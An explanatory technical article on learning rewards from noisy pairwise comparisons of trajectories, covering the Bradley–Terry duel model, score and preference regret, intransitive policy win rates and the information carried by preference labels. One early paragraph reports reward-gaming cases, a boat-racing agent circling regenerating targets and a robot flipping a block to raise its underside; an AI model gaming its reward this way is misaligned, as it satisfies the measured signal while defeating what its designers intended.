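# Learning reward from noisy comparisons of trajectories: the Bernoulli duel model and the effect of preference noise on regret

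## What does it mean to learn a reward from comparisons of trajectories?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. In the textbook version, each action receives a numerical reward, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can. Preference-based reinforcement learning replaces these numbers with comparisons. The agent makes two attempts at a task, a judge (usually a person) picks the better one, and that choice is the agent's only feedback. The agent has to work out what the judge values, and how to act accordingly, from many such choices, some of them mistaken.

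Suppose a robot carries a cup of tea from the kitchen to a table. At each step, the robot is in some *state*, which includes its position and whether the tea is still in the cup, and it takes an *action*, such as moving forward or left. The next state depends partly on chance, and the *transition dynamics* give the probability of each possible next state given the current state and action. The *episode* ends after a fixed number of steps, H, and its full sequence of states and actions is a *trajectory*, written τ. The robot picks its actions using a rule called a *policy*, written π. It chooses the policy, which produces the trajectory together with chance.

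Suppose there are two sensible policies for bringing someone tea. The short route crosses a rug and spills the tea in one run out of four, while the long route goes round the rug and never spills. The person waiting for the tea values a run across the rug without a spill at 3, a run by the long route at 2.5 and a spill at −1 (all these figures are invented). This hidden value is the trajectory's *score*, s(τ). A policy's score, s(π), is the average score of the trajectories it produces, so the short route scores ¾ × 3 − ¼ × 1 = 2 and the long route scores 2.5. The long route is the better policy, even though the best single trajectory is a run across the rug without a spill.

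In ordinary reinforcement learning, the robot would receive a reward at every step, such as a small penalty for each second and a large one for a spill, and its score would be the sum of these rewards. Here, the robot runs two episodes, a person watches both, and the robot receives only a 0 or 1 indicating which one the person preferred. It sees neither the scores nor the individual rewards. One such comparison is called a *duel*.

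### Why ask for comparisons at all?

A reward for carrying tea is easy to write down, but rewards for most tasks are harder. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. The reward has to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is not clear how anyone would define "well scrambled" in those terms. Rough substitutes tend to produce unintended behaviour. Novoseller (2021), in *Online Learning from Human Feedback with Applications to Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, retells two well-known cases. An agent in a boat-racing game earned points for hitting targets, so it never finished the race and instead circled through three targets that kept regenerating, crashing into things and catching fire on the way. A simulated robot meant to stack blocks earned reward for raising the underside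 of a block, so it learned to flip the block upside down. Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021), in *Dueling RL*, also point out that small changes to a reward can produce very different behaviour, so designers spend a lot of effort tuning it.

We ask people for comparisons rather than scores because their scores drift over time and many qualities have no natural scale. *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem* (Yue, Broder and colleagues) gives the taste of food as an example. Someone who can't say whether a soup deserves a 6 or a 7 can often say which of two soups is better.

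Comparisons are also quick to make. Contractors working for Christiano and colleagues averaged three to five seconds per comparison and gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. About an hour of a person's time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

Those contractors, though, saw clips only one or two seconds long, not whole episodes. *PAWS* (2026), a recent method for learning from preferences, also uses short segments, on the grounds that people cannot reliably compare long trajectories. The theoretical work of Novoseller et al. and Pacchiano et al. instead assumes that a person watches two complete episodes and then gives one answer. That seems reasonable for making a cup of tea, but it is hard to justify for an hour of driving.

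### What one bit leaves out

A reward-based learner receives 50 numbers from a 50-step episode, while a preference-based learner receives one bit from two such episodes, or 100 steps.

That bit doesn't show which steps were good or bad. If the person prefers the long run to the spilled one, the robot cannot tell whether the problem was the rug, its own speed, the turn just before the rug or the spill itself. It has to infer the cause from many duels between trajectories that differ in different ways. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Novoseller handles it by assuming that a trajectory's score is a sum of hidden rewards, one for each visit to a state-action pair. Each duel then gives noisy information about a weighted sum of these rewards, where the weights are the differences between the two trajectories' visit counts.

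Comparisons also leave the absolute level of the scores undetermined. Adding 100 to every trajectory's score changes no preference, because the feedback depends only on differences between scores, as *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) notes. Christiano and colleagues' data did not fix the level of the learned rewards, so they shifted the rewards to an average of zero before training the agent. The missing level doesn't affect the choice among policies, since every policy gains the same 100. It would matter for deciding whether to send the robot at all, because duels between routes can't show whether the person is delighted with the long route or barely tolerates it.

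### Regret

While the robot learns, somebody has to drink the tea or mop it up. *Regret* is the running total of that cost. In each round t the agent picks two policies, πₜ and πₜ′, runs each of them for one episode and receives a label. Score regret, in the form that Pacchiano and colleagues use, adds up how far the two policies fall short of the best policy π*, on average, over T rounds:

R(T) = Σₜ₌₁ᵀ [ s(π*) − ½ ( s(πₜ) + s(πₜ′) ) ]

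In the tea example, a round with one run by each route has a regret of ½ × (0.5 + 0) = 0.25. The regret is 0.5 if both runs go over the rug and 0 if both take the long route. The formula uses the policies' average scores, so a run over the rug that happens to leave it dry does not lower the regret. Adding a constant to every score does not change the regret either, so the unknown absolute level of the scores does not matter.

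An agent incurs no regret when it compares the best option with itself, but it also in effect stops gathering information, as *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) observes for the simpler problem without states. To keep learning, the agent therefore has to accept some regret. A robot that explores too little may settle on the rug for good and lose 0.5 in every round from then on, while too much exploration means it keeps spilling tea to confirm what it already knows.

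Some regret is unavoidable, so we judge an agent by how fast its regret grows. An agent that never improves loses the same amount each round, so its regret grows in proportion to T. Many of the bounds in this field grow like √T instead. If regret is at most C√T for some constant C, the average loss per round is at most C√T/T = C/√T, which shrinks towards zero as T grows. In *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026) say that any desirable algorithm should have sublinear regret, meaning that R(T)/T tends to 0.

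The guaranteed improvement is slow. If C = 10, another invented figure, the bound allows an average loss of 1 after 100 rounds, 0.1 after 10,000 and 0.01 after a million, so each tenfold improvement takes a hundred times as many duels. The tea robot would lose only 0.5 per round if it crossed the rug every time, so the bound tells us nothing useful about it until after 400 rounds.

Papers usually write such results with a tilde, as in Õ(√T). Plain O(√T) means "at most some constant times √T, once T is large". The tilde means that logarithmic factors are also omitted. For Pacchiano and colleagues, these are logarithms of T, the episode length, and the numbers of states and actions. Logarithms grow so slowly that √T · log T divided by T still approaches zero as T grows. But the natural logarithm of a million is about 14, and its square is about 190, so two algorithms with the same Õ can perform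 very differently over any number of comparisons a person would be willing to make. In one of Novoseller's experiments, for example, people wearing a walking exoskeleton compared each gait with the previous one, and the learning phase yielded at most 29 comparisons per person.

Someone who only wants a good policy at the end, and doesn't care what happens during learning, can measure *sample complexity* instead of regret. This is the number of duels an algorithm needs before it can name a policy whose score is within ε of the best, with probability at least 1 − δ. (Algorithms with such a guarantee are called PAC, for "probably approximately correct".) Sample complexity counts every duel equally, whereas regret gives more weight to duels between bad options, so the choice of measure changes which algorithms look good. Yue and colleagues noted that the most efficient methods for finding the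 best item through noisy comparisons do poorly on regret, because they use too many comparisons on items far from the top. Sample complexity suits a robot that practises in a simulator, where mistakes do no harm and only the number of questions put to the person matters. Christiano and colleagues were roughly in this situation. Regret is the more sensible measure for a robot that practises in a living room, or an exoskeleton strapped to someone's legs.

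A bound on the number of duels needed to find the best option can also give a bound on regret. Over T duels, an agent can use the first N to find the best option with error probability 1/T, then play that option against itself for the rest. Its regret is at most N times the largest possible loss per duel, plus the loss from having picked the wrong option. Busa-Fekete and colleagues show that this second term is at most a constant on average.

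### The same problem without states

Without states, the problem becomes a *bandit* problem, named after the slot machine. In each round, the agent chooses one of a fixed set of options, called arms, and gets a noisy payoff. Its choice doesn't affect later rounds. In a *dueling bandit* problem, the agent instead chooses two arms and learns only which one won. Each pair of arms has a fixed probability that the first beats the second, and each duel is an independent draw with that probability.

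These probabilities need not be consistent with one another. Busa-Fekete and colleagues warn that they may contain cycles, in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, and it is then unclear what "the best arm" means. The usual solution is to assume that each arm has a hidden score and that the arm with the higher score wins more often than not. This assumption rules out cycles, but it is a substantive claim about the judge and could be false.

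Score regret is undefined without scores, so much of the bandit literature instead measures *preference regret*, which is how far the best arm's probability of beating the arms played exceeds one half. When scores exist and lie between −1 and 1, Pacchiano and colleagues show that preference regret is between about 13% and 50% of score regret, so a bound on one gives a bound on the other. With much larger scores, preference regret can be a much smaller fraction of score regret, because a probability cannot exceed 1 however large the gap in scores.

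This is harder with trajectories because the robot chooses only a policy, whereas a bandit agent chooses exactly what the person compares. Sometimes the robot takes the short route without a spill, and the person rightly prefers that run to the long route. The robot has to see enough runs to learn that the spills outweigh the runs without one. If it doesn't know the transition dynamics either, it must also learn how often the rug causes a spill. It can learn that directly from the state transitions it observes, so it needs the one-bit labels only to learn how much the person minds.

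Scores may also depend on the whole history of an episode. For example, the person might forgive the robot for walking in front of the television once, but not twice. No sum of rewards for single steps can express that unless the state includes a counter. Such a score is *non-Markovian*, and the best policy for it may need to remember what the robot has already done. This greatly increases the number of candidate policies. A small test problem in Novoseller's thesis has 3 states, 2 actions and 4 steps, which gives 2¹² = 4,096 deterministic policies that depend only on the current state and time step. If a policy may depend on every state visited so far, there are 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 possible histories with two choices for each, which gives 2¹²⁰, or about 10³⁶, policies (this second count is not Novoseller's). Novoseller avoids this increase by assuming that scores add up step by step. Pacchiano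 and colleagues allow the general case, and much of the technical work in their paper deals with it.

### Where the field came from

The dueling bandit problem began with Yue and Joachims (2009), who in *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem* wanted to tune a search engine while people used it. Clicks are a poor guide to how good a page of results is, partly because people click on whatever is near the top, but if the engine mixes two rankings into one list, the clicks show fairly reliably which ranking people prefer. Yue and Joachims modeled this with a hidden value function and proved sublinear regret for a simple algorithm, while Yue and colleagues worked out the version with a finite set of arms at the same time. Researchers had been training reinforcement learning agents on human ratings and rankings for some years when Christiano and colleagues,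 in 2017, scaled the idea up to deep neural networks, Atari games and simulated robots. Their evidence was experimental, and regret analysis for trajectories followed between 2019 and 2021. Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, which was already circulating in 2019, claimed the first regret guarantee for preference-based reinforcement learning, but it holds only in the limit of many rounds and on average over a prior distribution of environments. Xu and colleagues studied sample complexity in 2020, and a year later Pacchiano and colleagues gave regret bounds for a finite number of rounds and for history-dependent scores. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) finds a fair amount of research on preference-based bandits but only a few works that bring preferences into reinforcement learning. In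 September 2026, Ben Yahmed and colleagues claimed that learning from preferences can be as statistically efficient as learning from observed rewards, but their result is for bandits.

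## How does the Bernoulli duel model turn two trajectories into a noisy label?

The tea robot has finished its two runs. Each run has a score that the robot cannot see, and the person watching gives a single answer. The Bernoulli duel model gets from the scores to the answer by subtracting one score from the other, turning the gap into a probability and flipping a coin with that bias. The result of the flip is the label. ("Bernoulli" is the statistician's name for a variable that equals 1 with some probability and 0 otherwise.)

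Pacchiano and colleagues build the score from a *feature map* φ and a list of weights w*. The feature map turns a whole trajectory into d numbers, written φ(τ), and the weights express how much the judge cares about each number. The score is the weighted sum:

s(τ) = ⟨φ(τ), w*⟩ = φ₁(τ)·w*₁ + … + φ_d(τ)·w*_d

The agent knows φ and has to learn w*. Three features are enough for the tea robot: a constant 1, a 1 if it took the long route, and a 1 if it spilled. With the weights (3, −0.5, −4), a dry run across the rug scores 3, the long route scores 2.5 and a spill on the rug scores −1, as before.

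The label o is 1 if the judge prefers τ₁ and 0 if the judge prefers τ₂, and

P(o = 1) = σ(s(τ₁) − s(τ₂)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The *link function* σ is here the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals ½ when the score gap is zero. This choice gives the Bradley–Terry model (1952). Elo chess ratings use the same formula, with a score gap of 1 corresponding to about 174 Elo points.

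| Score gap Δ | Probability that the first trajectory wins | Odds | Expected losses in 1,000 duels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 1 to 1 | 500 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 2.7 to 1 | 269 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 7.4 to 1 | 119 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 148 to 1 | 7 |

The logarithm of the odds equals the score gap, so each extra unit of score multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7. Pacchiano and colleagues describe the probability as "essentially proportional" to the score difference, but this is roughly true only for small gaps, where σ(Δ) is close to ½ + Δ/4. At a gap of 5, that approximation would give a probability of 175%.

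In the tea robot example, the person prefers crossing the rug without a spill to taking the long route in 62% of duels, and prefers the long route to a spill in 97%.

### What the assumptions are for

Knowing the features makes the problem much smaller. The test problem in Novoseller's thesis, with 3 states, 2 actions and 4 steps, allows up to 6⁴ = 1,296 sequences of states and actions. Features let the agent estimate only d weights instead of a separate score for each sequence. The agent also learns from each duel about every other trajectory that shares features with the two compared. The framework of Pacchiano and colleagues does eliminate the need to hand-craft numeric reward models, as they say, but some of the hand-crafting moves into φ because somebody has to choose the features. If the designer leaves out the spill feature, the robot has no weight to represent the person's dislike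 of spills.

The features describe the whole trajectory, so they don't have to be sums over steps. For example, a feature could equal 1 if the robot walked in front of the television at least twice, so the model allows non-Markovian scores. Summing over steps is the special case φ(τ) = Σₕ φ(sₕ, aₕ). The score must still be linear in the features the designer picks.

The next assumption limits the lengths of the two vectors to ‖w*‖ ≤ W and ‖φ(τ)‖ ≤ B, for known W and B. Scores are then at most WB in size, and gaps at most 2WB. Every preference probability therefore lies between σ(−2WB) and σ(2WB), which rules out a judge who never makes a mistake. The assumption also keeps the constant κ finite, through which the flat ends of the S-curve enter the regret bounds. The limit on gaps can be very loose. The tea robot's weights have length 5.02 and its features have length at most 1.41, which only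 guarantees gaps below about 14.2, while the largest real gap is 4. If the features add up over steps, B can grow in proportion to episode length.

An agent that knows the link can work out the gap between two trajectories' scores from how often one beats the other. Under the logistic link, if one trajectory wins 73.1% of a very large number of duels, the gap is ln(0.731/0.269) ≈ 1. Any other strictly increasing link would also work if the agent knew it. The logistic link is also convenient because, with a small penalty on large weights, the likelihood of the observed labels has a single peak, so one set of weights fits best.

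Zhang and Ying (2025), in *Sign-SZPO*, argue that a simple, known logistic curve does not adequately describe human preferences, which vary over time and between people. In one of their simulations, on a small grid world, they generated labels from a linear link and tested standard methods that assume a logistic one. The methods that learn a reward from the labels, explicitly or implicitly, learned much worse policies than they had with the correct link. Zhang and Ying's own algorithm does not use the link's formula and assumes only that the link is smooth, increasing and symmetric around ½. It uses a majority vote to decide which of two policies is better.

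The last assumption is that, given the two trajectories, each label is independent of earlier labels, so errors average out. With a gap of 1, a hundred labels on the same pair should give about 73 wins for the better trajectory, with a standard deviation of 4.4. If a person instead remembers their first answer and repeats it a hundred times, the labels carry only as much information as one, and an agent that treats them as independent will be far too confident.

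### Where the logistic curve comes from

The formula looks arbitrary, but it follows exactly from a simple story about perception. Suppose the judge doesn't see the true scores either. The judge forms a rough impression of each trajectory, equal to its score plus a random error, and picks the one with the better impression:

u₁ = s₁ + g₁ and u₂ = s₂ + g₂

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two scores, and g₁ and g₂ are independent errors from the *Gumbel distribution*, a bell curve with a longer tail on the right. A Gumbel error is at most x with probability exp(−e^(−x)).

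Suppose the first impression comes out at x. Its probability density there is e^(s₁−x) · exp(−e^(s₁−x)). The judge picks τ₁ if the second impression is below x, which has probability exp(−e^(s₂−x)). Multiplying the two and integrating over all x gives

P(u₁ > u₂) = ∫ e^(s₁−x) · exp(−e^(−x) · (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂))) dx

Substituting z = e^(−x) turns the integral into e^(s₁) ∫₀^∞ exp(−z · (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂))) dz, which equals e^(s₁)/(e^(s₁) + e^(s₂)). Dividing top and bottom by e^(s₁) gives 1/(1 + e^(−(s₁−s₂))), the logistic link. If the errors are 1/β times as wide, the same calculation gives σ(βΔ), where β is the *inverse temperature*. A judge with a large β makes small errors and so is consistent.

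If the errors instead come from a normal distribution, we get a model that the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed in 1927 for comparisons of things like weights and handwriting samples. If each error has standard deviation v, the first trajectory wins with probability Φ(Δ/(v√2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The two models give similar probabilities when the gap is small. If the difference between the two errors has the same spread in both models, a gap of 1 gives 70.9% under Thurstone's model and 73.1% under Bradley–Terry, and a gap of 2 gives 86.5% and 88.1%. The models differ much more at large gaps. At a gap of 10, the worse trajectory wins about once in 22,000 duels under Bradley–Terry and about once in 57 million under Thurstone's model. Because these upsets are so rare, an experimenter would need an enormous number of lopsided duels to find out which model is right.

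The derivation shows that the logistic link is coherent, but it doesn't show that people's errors have this shape. It also assumes that the errors are equally large for every trajectory and unrelated to each other. Thurstone treated this as one special case of a more general model. The assumption seems doubtful for long episodes, where some runs are surely much harder to judge than others.

### What no number of duels can reveal

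Duels give no information about the absolute level of the scores. The tea robot's first feature is 1 for every trajectory, so it cancels in φ(τ₁) − φ(τ₂), and changing its weight from 3 to any other number would not affect the probabilities. The same is true of any combination of features that is equal across all trajectories. This also rules out some standard reinforcement learning algorithms, such as Q-learning, that estimate how much reward will follow each action. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* that preferences cannot give an unbiased estimate of that quantity, because any offset in the rewards produces the same preferences.

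The labels also can't reveal the scale of the scores unless β is known. They depend only on the product βΔ, so doubling every score and halving β leaves their probabilities unchanged. A careful judge who doesn't much mind spills and a careless one who hates them can produce identical labels. Zhang and Ying's experiments with simulated robots show how arbitrary the units are. They multiplied the score gap by a constant that plays the role of β, which they call the judge's expertise, and set it to 0.003 for a running robot called HalfCheetah and 0.001 for a hopping one called Hopper. The raw scores were so large that the gaps had to shrink to between about −3 and 3 for the labels to be noisy at all. On HalfCheetah, a gap of 1,000 points gives the better run a 95% chance of winning.

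Pacchiano and colleagues set β to 1, so the size of w* also reflects how consistent the judge is. Neither the scale nor the constant affects which policy is best. But with β fixed at 1, bounding the scores through the limits W and B also assumes that the judge is fairly noisy. If both limits are at most 1, the gap between two scores can't exceed 2, and the judge will pick the worst possible trajectory over the best possible one at least about 12% of the time.

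### A better policy can lose most of its duels

In practice, the agent chooses two policies, the environment randomly draws a trajectory from each, and the judge then randomly draws a label. In a duel between the short and the long route, the short route avoids spilling the tea three times in four and then wins 62% of the time. When it spills, it wins 3% of the time, so it wins 47.4% of duels overall. About three quarters of the variance in the label comes from the judge's randomness and the rest from the spills. The agent can account for the spills because it observes them, but it can't observe the judge's errors.

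Pacchiano and colleagues also define a preference between policies, by putting the average scores into the link:

P(π₁ ≻ π₂) = σ(s(π₁) − s(π₂))

The rate at which π₁ wins is E[σ(s(τ₁) − s(τ₂))], which applies σ to each pair of trajectories and then averages. The policy-level formula instead applies σ to the average difference, so it can give a different number. For the tea robot, it gives the long route a 62.2% chance of beating the short one, while the actual win rate is 52.6%. Both numbers are above 50% here, but in other cases the formula and the win rate can rank the two policies in opposite orders.

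Suppose policy A scores 10 with probability 0.2 and −1 otherwise, while policy B always scores 0 (these figures are invented). A's average score is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, so A is better, and the policy-level formula has it winning 76.9% of the time. Its actual win rate is

0.2 × σ(10) + 0.8 × σ(−1) ≈ 0.200 + 0.215 = 41.5%

The judge values A's lucky runs highly, but a win by 10 counts as one win because the label doesn't record the margin.

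Xu and colleagues give a starker case with a judge who makes no mistakes. One policy earns 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, and another always earns 0.01. The first earns ten times as much on average and wins 10% of the duels. They also construct three policies that beat each other in a circle:

| Policy | What it earns | Average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| π₀ | 1 with probability 0.2, otherwise 0.01 | 0.208 | beats π₂ in 52% of duels |
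| π₁ | always 0.02 | 0.020 | beats π₀ in 80% of duels |
| π₂ | 0.5 with probability 0.6, otherwise 0 | 0.300 | beats π₁ in 60% of duels |

In this example, every trajectory has a definite score and the judge makes no mistakes, but counting wins still cannot identify a best policy. Policies can beat one another in a cycle even though the hidden scores rule out cycles between trajectories.

Noise can help duels rank the routes correctly. With β = 1, the person judging the tea robot picks the long route slightly more often than not, which is the right order. If the person were twice as consistent, the short route would win 54.9% of duels. If the person never made a mistake, it would win 75%, because it is dry three times in four and wins whenever it is dry. The noisier the judge, the smaller the part of the S-curve that the gaps cover, and a small part of a smooth curve is nearly straight.

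A linear link removes the problem. Xu and colleagues prove that if the preference probability is ½ plus a constant times the score gap, a policy's win rate depends only on the average scores, because averaging a linear function gives the same result as applying it to the average. Novoseller and colleagues had assumed a link of this kind. The labels are weak, though, because the constant must be small enough to keep every probability from exceeding 1. Two runs of A can differ by 11 points, so the constant can be at most 1/22, and A would then beat B in only 55.5% of duels. Xu and colleagues also show that deterministic transitions remove the problem, since each policy then produces a single trajectory.

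For the general case, they assume that a better policy beats a worse one by a margin at least proportional to the difference in their average scores. They note that this holds under models such as Bradley–Terry. That is true if the model applies to policies, but if it applies to trajectories, A and B are a counterexample.

Another solution is to show the judge more than one trajectory at a time. Zhang and Ying let the agent submit two batches of D trajectories each, and the judge compares the batches' average scores. With D = 1, A wins 41.5% of its duels against B. With D = 2 it wins 52.9%, with D = 5 it wins 65.9%, and as D grows the win rate approaches the policy-level 76.9%. Zhang and Ying prove that when scores lie between 0 and H, the judge can reliably tell two policies apart once their average scores differ by more than about H/√D, up to logarithmic factors. For single trajectories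 this threshold is about H, the entire range of possible scores, so the guarantee is useless. Halving the threshold takes four times as many trajectories per batch, and Zhang and Ying acknowledge that people may not be able to average over large batches accurately.

How much this matters in ordinary environments is less clear. The example of A and B and those of Xu and colleagues are constructed to produce the problem, since each includes a policy with rare, very good outcomes. Zhang and Ying also ran their algorithm with single-trajectory duels on the grid world, where random disturbances could change the agent's moves, and it did almost as well as the best of the methods that knew the true link.

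Only an agent that counts wins per policy makes this mistake. Pacchiano and colleagues' algorithm, LPbRL, fits w* to the features of the trajectories that the judge compared, then averages the estimated scores over each policy's trajectories. It would estimate that A's bad runs lose to B by about 1 and that A's lucky runs win by a lot, and compute the average from those estimates. To rank A first, it must estimate that the lucky runs win by more than 4, and the only evidence for that is how rarely the judge gets those duels wrong. Converting those frequencies into scores also requires the right link function, so the mismatch is a much bigger obstacle for Zhang and Ying, who don't assume one.

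### Score regret and preference regret

Score regret measures the shortfall of the chosen policies in average score, and preference regret measures it in chances of winning a duel:

R_pref(T) = max_π Σₜ₌₁ᵀ ½ [ P(π ≻ πₜ) + P(π ≻ πₜ′) − 1 ]

In the round where the tea robot made one run by each route, the score regret was 0.25. For the same round, the policy-level formula gives a preference regret of ½ × (0.622 + 0.5 − 1) = 0.061.

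Pacchiano and colleagues call the two kinds of regret equivalent because, when W and B are at most 1, their ratio stays within the range of 13% to 50% mentioned earlier:

R_score / (2(e + 1)) ≤ R_pref ≤ R_score / 2

The link function is increasing, so the policy with the highest average score is also the most likely to beat any given opponent. If its average score is x higher than the opponent's, its chance of winning exceeds one half by (eˣ − 1)/(2(eˣ + 1)), which is between x/(2(e + 1)) and x/2. The proof covers only x between 0 and 1, although the paper's assumptions allow gaps up to 2. The bounds still hold, since the lower one is valid up to about 3.5 and the upper one for any gap. A slightly tighter calculation shows that for gaps up to 2, preference regret is between 19% and 25% of score regret.

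Both steps use the policy-level formula, in which the probability depends only on the average scores, and neither works for actual win rates. An agent that always plays B against itself loses 1.2 points of score per round, but it has no preference regret if P means the share of duels won, because A wins less than half of its duels against B. Keeping the scores between −1 and 1 makes this discrepancy much smaller but doesn't remove it. If B always scores −0.9, and A scores 1 with probability 0.06 and −1 otherwise, then A is better by 0.02 on average but wins only 49.87% of its duels against B. If the agent sticks with B, its score regret grows every round while its preference regret stays at zero, so no constant multiple of preference regret can bound score regret.

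Pacchiano and colleagues prove bounds on their algorithm's score regret, so the bounds don't depend on this equivalence. We need the equivalence to get from those bounds to a statement about preferences, and that statement concerns a quantity that the judge's labels don't measure directly.

*Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* starts from the win rate instead. In each episode the agent runs its own policy once and a fixed reference policy π₀ once, and the judge compares the two runs. The reference might be a policy that someone has already approved as safe, or a pretrained model. The value of a policy π is its chance of winning such a duel:

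L(π) = E[ σ(s(τ) − s(τ₀)) ], with τ from π and τ₀ from π₀

Regret is the total shortfall of L(πₜ) from the highest achievable L. In L, the average is outside the link, as it is in the labels, so with an ideal judge each label is an unbiased estimate of the value of the policy the agent has just run. Since L is a probability, no episode can add more than 1 to the regret. The reference policy's runs don't count towards the regret.

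The policy with the highest L may not have the highest average score, and changing the reference can change which policy has the highest L. With B as the reference, A has a value of 0.415 and B has 0.5, so the agent should learn to play B. If the reference always scores 10, A ties with it on lucky runs and has a value of about 0.1, while B almost never wins, so the agent should learn to play A. Someone who cares about average scores would want A in both cases. A bound on this regret therefore can't replace a bound on score regret, even when both grow like √T.

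## How does noise in a preference differ from noise in a reward?

Suppose the tea robot came with a meter that read out the score of each run, with some error. After a run with score r, the meter would show

y = r + error

where the error averages zero and has variance v. This is *reward noise*. The person who watches two runs gives a label o instead, and we can write the label in the same form:

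o = σ(Δ) + error

This error also averages zero. Its variance is p(1 − p), where p = σ(Δ) is the probability that the first run wins.

The error in a reward meter's reading can have any variance, regardless of how good the trajectory is. The variance of *preference noise* is determined by the gap in reward between the two trajectories. The label is 0 or 1, so its error lies between −1 and 1 and its variance can't exceed ¼. The variance is ¼ when the trajectories are equally good, 0.105 at a gap of 2 and 0.0066 at a gap of 5. We can reduce reward noise by using a better meter, but if we have only one judge, we can reduce the noise in the labels only by comparing different trajectories.

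The average of many meter readings also converges to r itself, while the average of many labels converges to σ(Δ), so the agent has to invert σ to find Δ. If the better trajectory wins every duel, the observed win rate is 100% and the estimated gap is infinite. In 100 duels at a true gap of 5, there is a 51% chance of this happening. Limiting or penalizing large weights keeps the estimate finite, but the limit or penalty then determines the estimate more than the labels do. Meter readings also show the level of the scores, which duels can't reveal.

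### How much does one observation tell?

The usual measure of an observation's precision is its *Fisher information*. This is the variance of the derivative of the observation's log-probability with respect to the unknown quantity. If each observation has information I, n independent observations give a standard error of about 1/√(nI) when n is large.

If a meter measures a reward r with a normally distributed error of mean zero and variance v, the derivative of the log-likelihood of a reading y with respect to r is (y − r)/v. The variance of this derivative is the Fisher information, v/v² = 1/v, so halving v doubles the information, whatever the value of r.

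For a duel, the logarithm is o·ln p + (1 − o)·ln(1 − p). Its derivative with respect to p is (o − p)/(p(1 − p)), which has variance 1/(p(1 − p)). To get the derivative with respect to Δ, we multiply by the slope of the link. The slope of the logistic link happens to be p(1 − p) as well, so everything cancels except o − p, and

- information about p: 1/(p(1 − p))
- information about Δ: p(1 − p)

The information a label gives about p, the probability that the judge prefers the first trajectory, is the reciprocal of the information it gives about the reward gap Δ. As the gap grows, the label becomes less noisy, which makes p easier to estimate. But the logistic curve relating Δ to p also flattens, and the information about Δ depends on the square of the curve's slope, so the flattening outweighs the drop in noise. When the judge is nearly certain, a few labels are therefore enough to learn which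 trajectory is better, but estimating the size of the gap takes many more.

The table shows the effect for the logistic link with β = 1. The figures are calculated from the formulas above, not taken from a paper. The third column gives the number of duels needed for a majority vote to pick the better trajectory with at least 95% probability. The last two columns give the effort needed to measure the gap with a standard error of 0.1, first using duels and then using a meter with v = 1 that reads both trajectories.

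| Gap Δ | Label variance | Duels to find the winner | Duels to measure the gap | Pairs of meter readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | (no winner) | 400 | 200 |
| 1 | 0.197 | 11 | 510 | 200 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 3 | 950 | 200 |
| 5 | 0.0066 | 1 | 15,000 | 200 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 1 | 2.2 million | 200 |

These numbers are large because upsets are rare. When the gap is large, it is roughly the logarithm of the ratio of wins to upsets, and almost all the uncertainty comes from the count of upsets. Estimating the gap with a standard error of 0.1 requires knowing that count to within about 10%, which takes about 100 upsets. At a gap of 10, an upset happens once in 22,000 duels, so the agent needs 2.2 million duels.

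Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, give the same relation in terms of errors, where the error in a score is roughly the error in the preference probability divided by the slope of the link function. An error of 0.01 in the probability means an error of 0.04 in the reward gap when the trajectories have equal reward, and of about 1.5 when the gap is 5. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) derives an error bound with p(1 − p) in the denominator and concludes that people should compare items that are fairly close in reward.

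Chen and colleagues point out that if the agent always compares its new attempts with those of a weak old policy, the new attempts nearly always win, so the labels give little information about which of them is best. For example, two trajectories that score 5 and 6 points more than a weak opponent beat it 99.3% and 99.8% of the time. Measuring the one-point difference between them to within 0.1 takes about 111,000 duels against the weak opponent, but about 510 if they face each other.

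### Is a meter reading worth more than a duel?

The label loses information in two ways. The judge's impressions are unsteady, and the judge reports only which impression was higher. The Gumbel model behind the logistic link lets us separate these losses. If the judge reported the difference between the two impressions, each report would have Fisher information ⅓ about the gap, however large the gap. The label has Fisher information ¼ at a gap of zero, so reporting only the winner loses a quarter of the information there. The loss rises to about two thirds at a gap of 2 and 98% at a gap of 5. Labels from lopsided duels are therefore uninformative mostly because they omit the margin, and much less because the judge is unsteady.

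A pair of meter readings gives information 1/(2v) about the gap, so it is more informative than a duel when v is below 1/(2p(1 − p)). This threshold is 2 for equal trajectories and about 75 for a gap of 5. At a gap of 5, a pair of readings is therefore still more informative than a duel even if each reading has a typical error of 8 points.

Direct comparisons can be more accurate than comparisons derived from numerical scores, even though scores can be converted into comparisons and comparisons can't be converted into scores. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested this in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, using seven experiments with 100 people each on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Some people scored items and others compared them in pairs, and the researchers converted the scores into comparisons. The converted comparisons were worse in all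 seven tasks. When people judged the areas of circles, 18% of the converted comparisons were wrong, against 6% of the direct ones. For distances between cities, the error rates were 46% and 17%. The quality of advertising taglines has no correct answer, so the researchers measured how often people disagreed with each other, and the rates were nearly the same (31% and 29%). Direct comparisons were also faster in every task.

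People evidently don't compare two things by scoring each and subtracting. Even when the same person gives both scores and comparisons, the errors differ, and we have to measure both kinds of error. None of the tasks involved watching a trajectory, though, and most had a factual answer.

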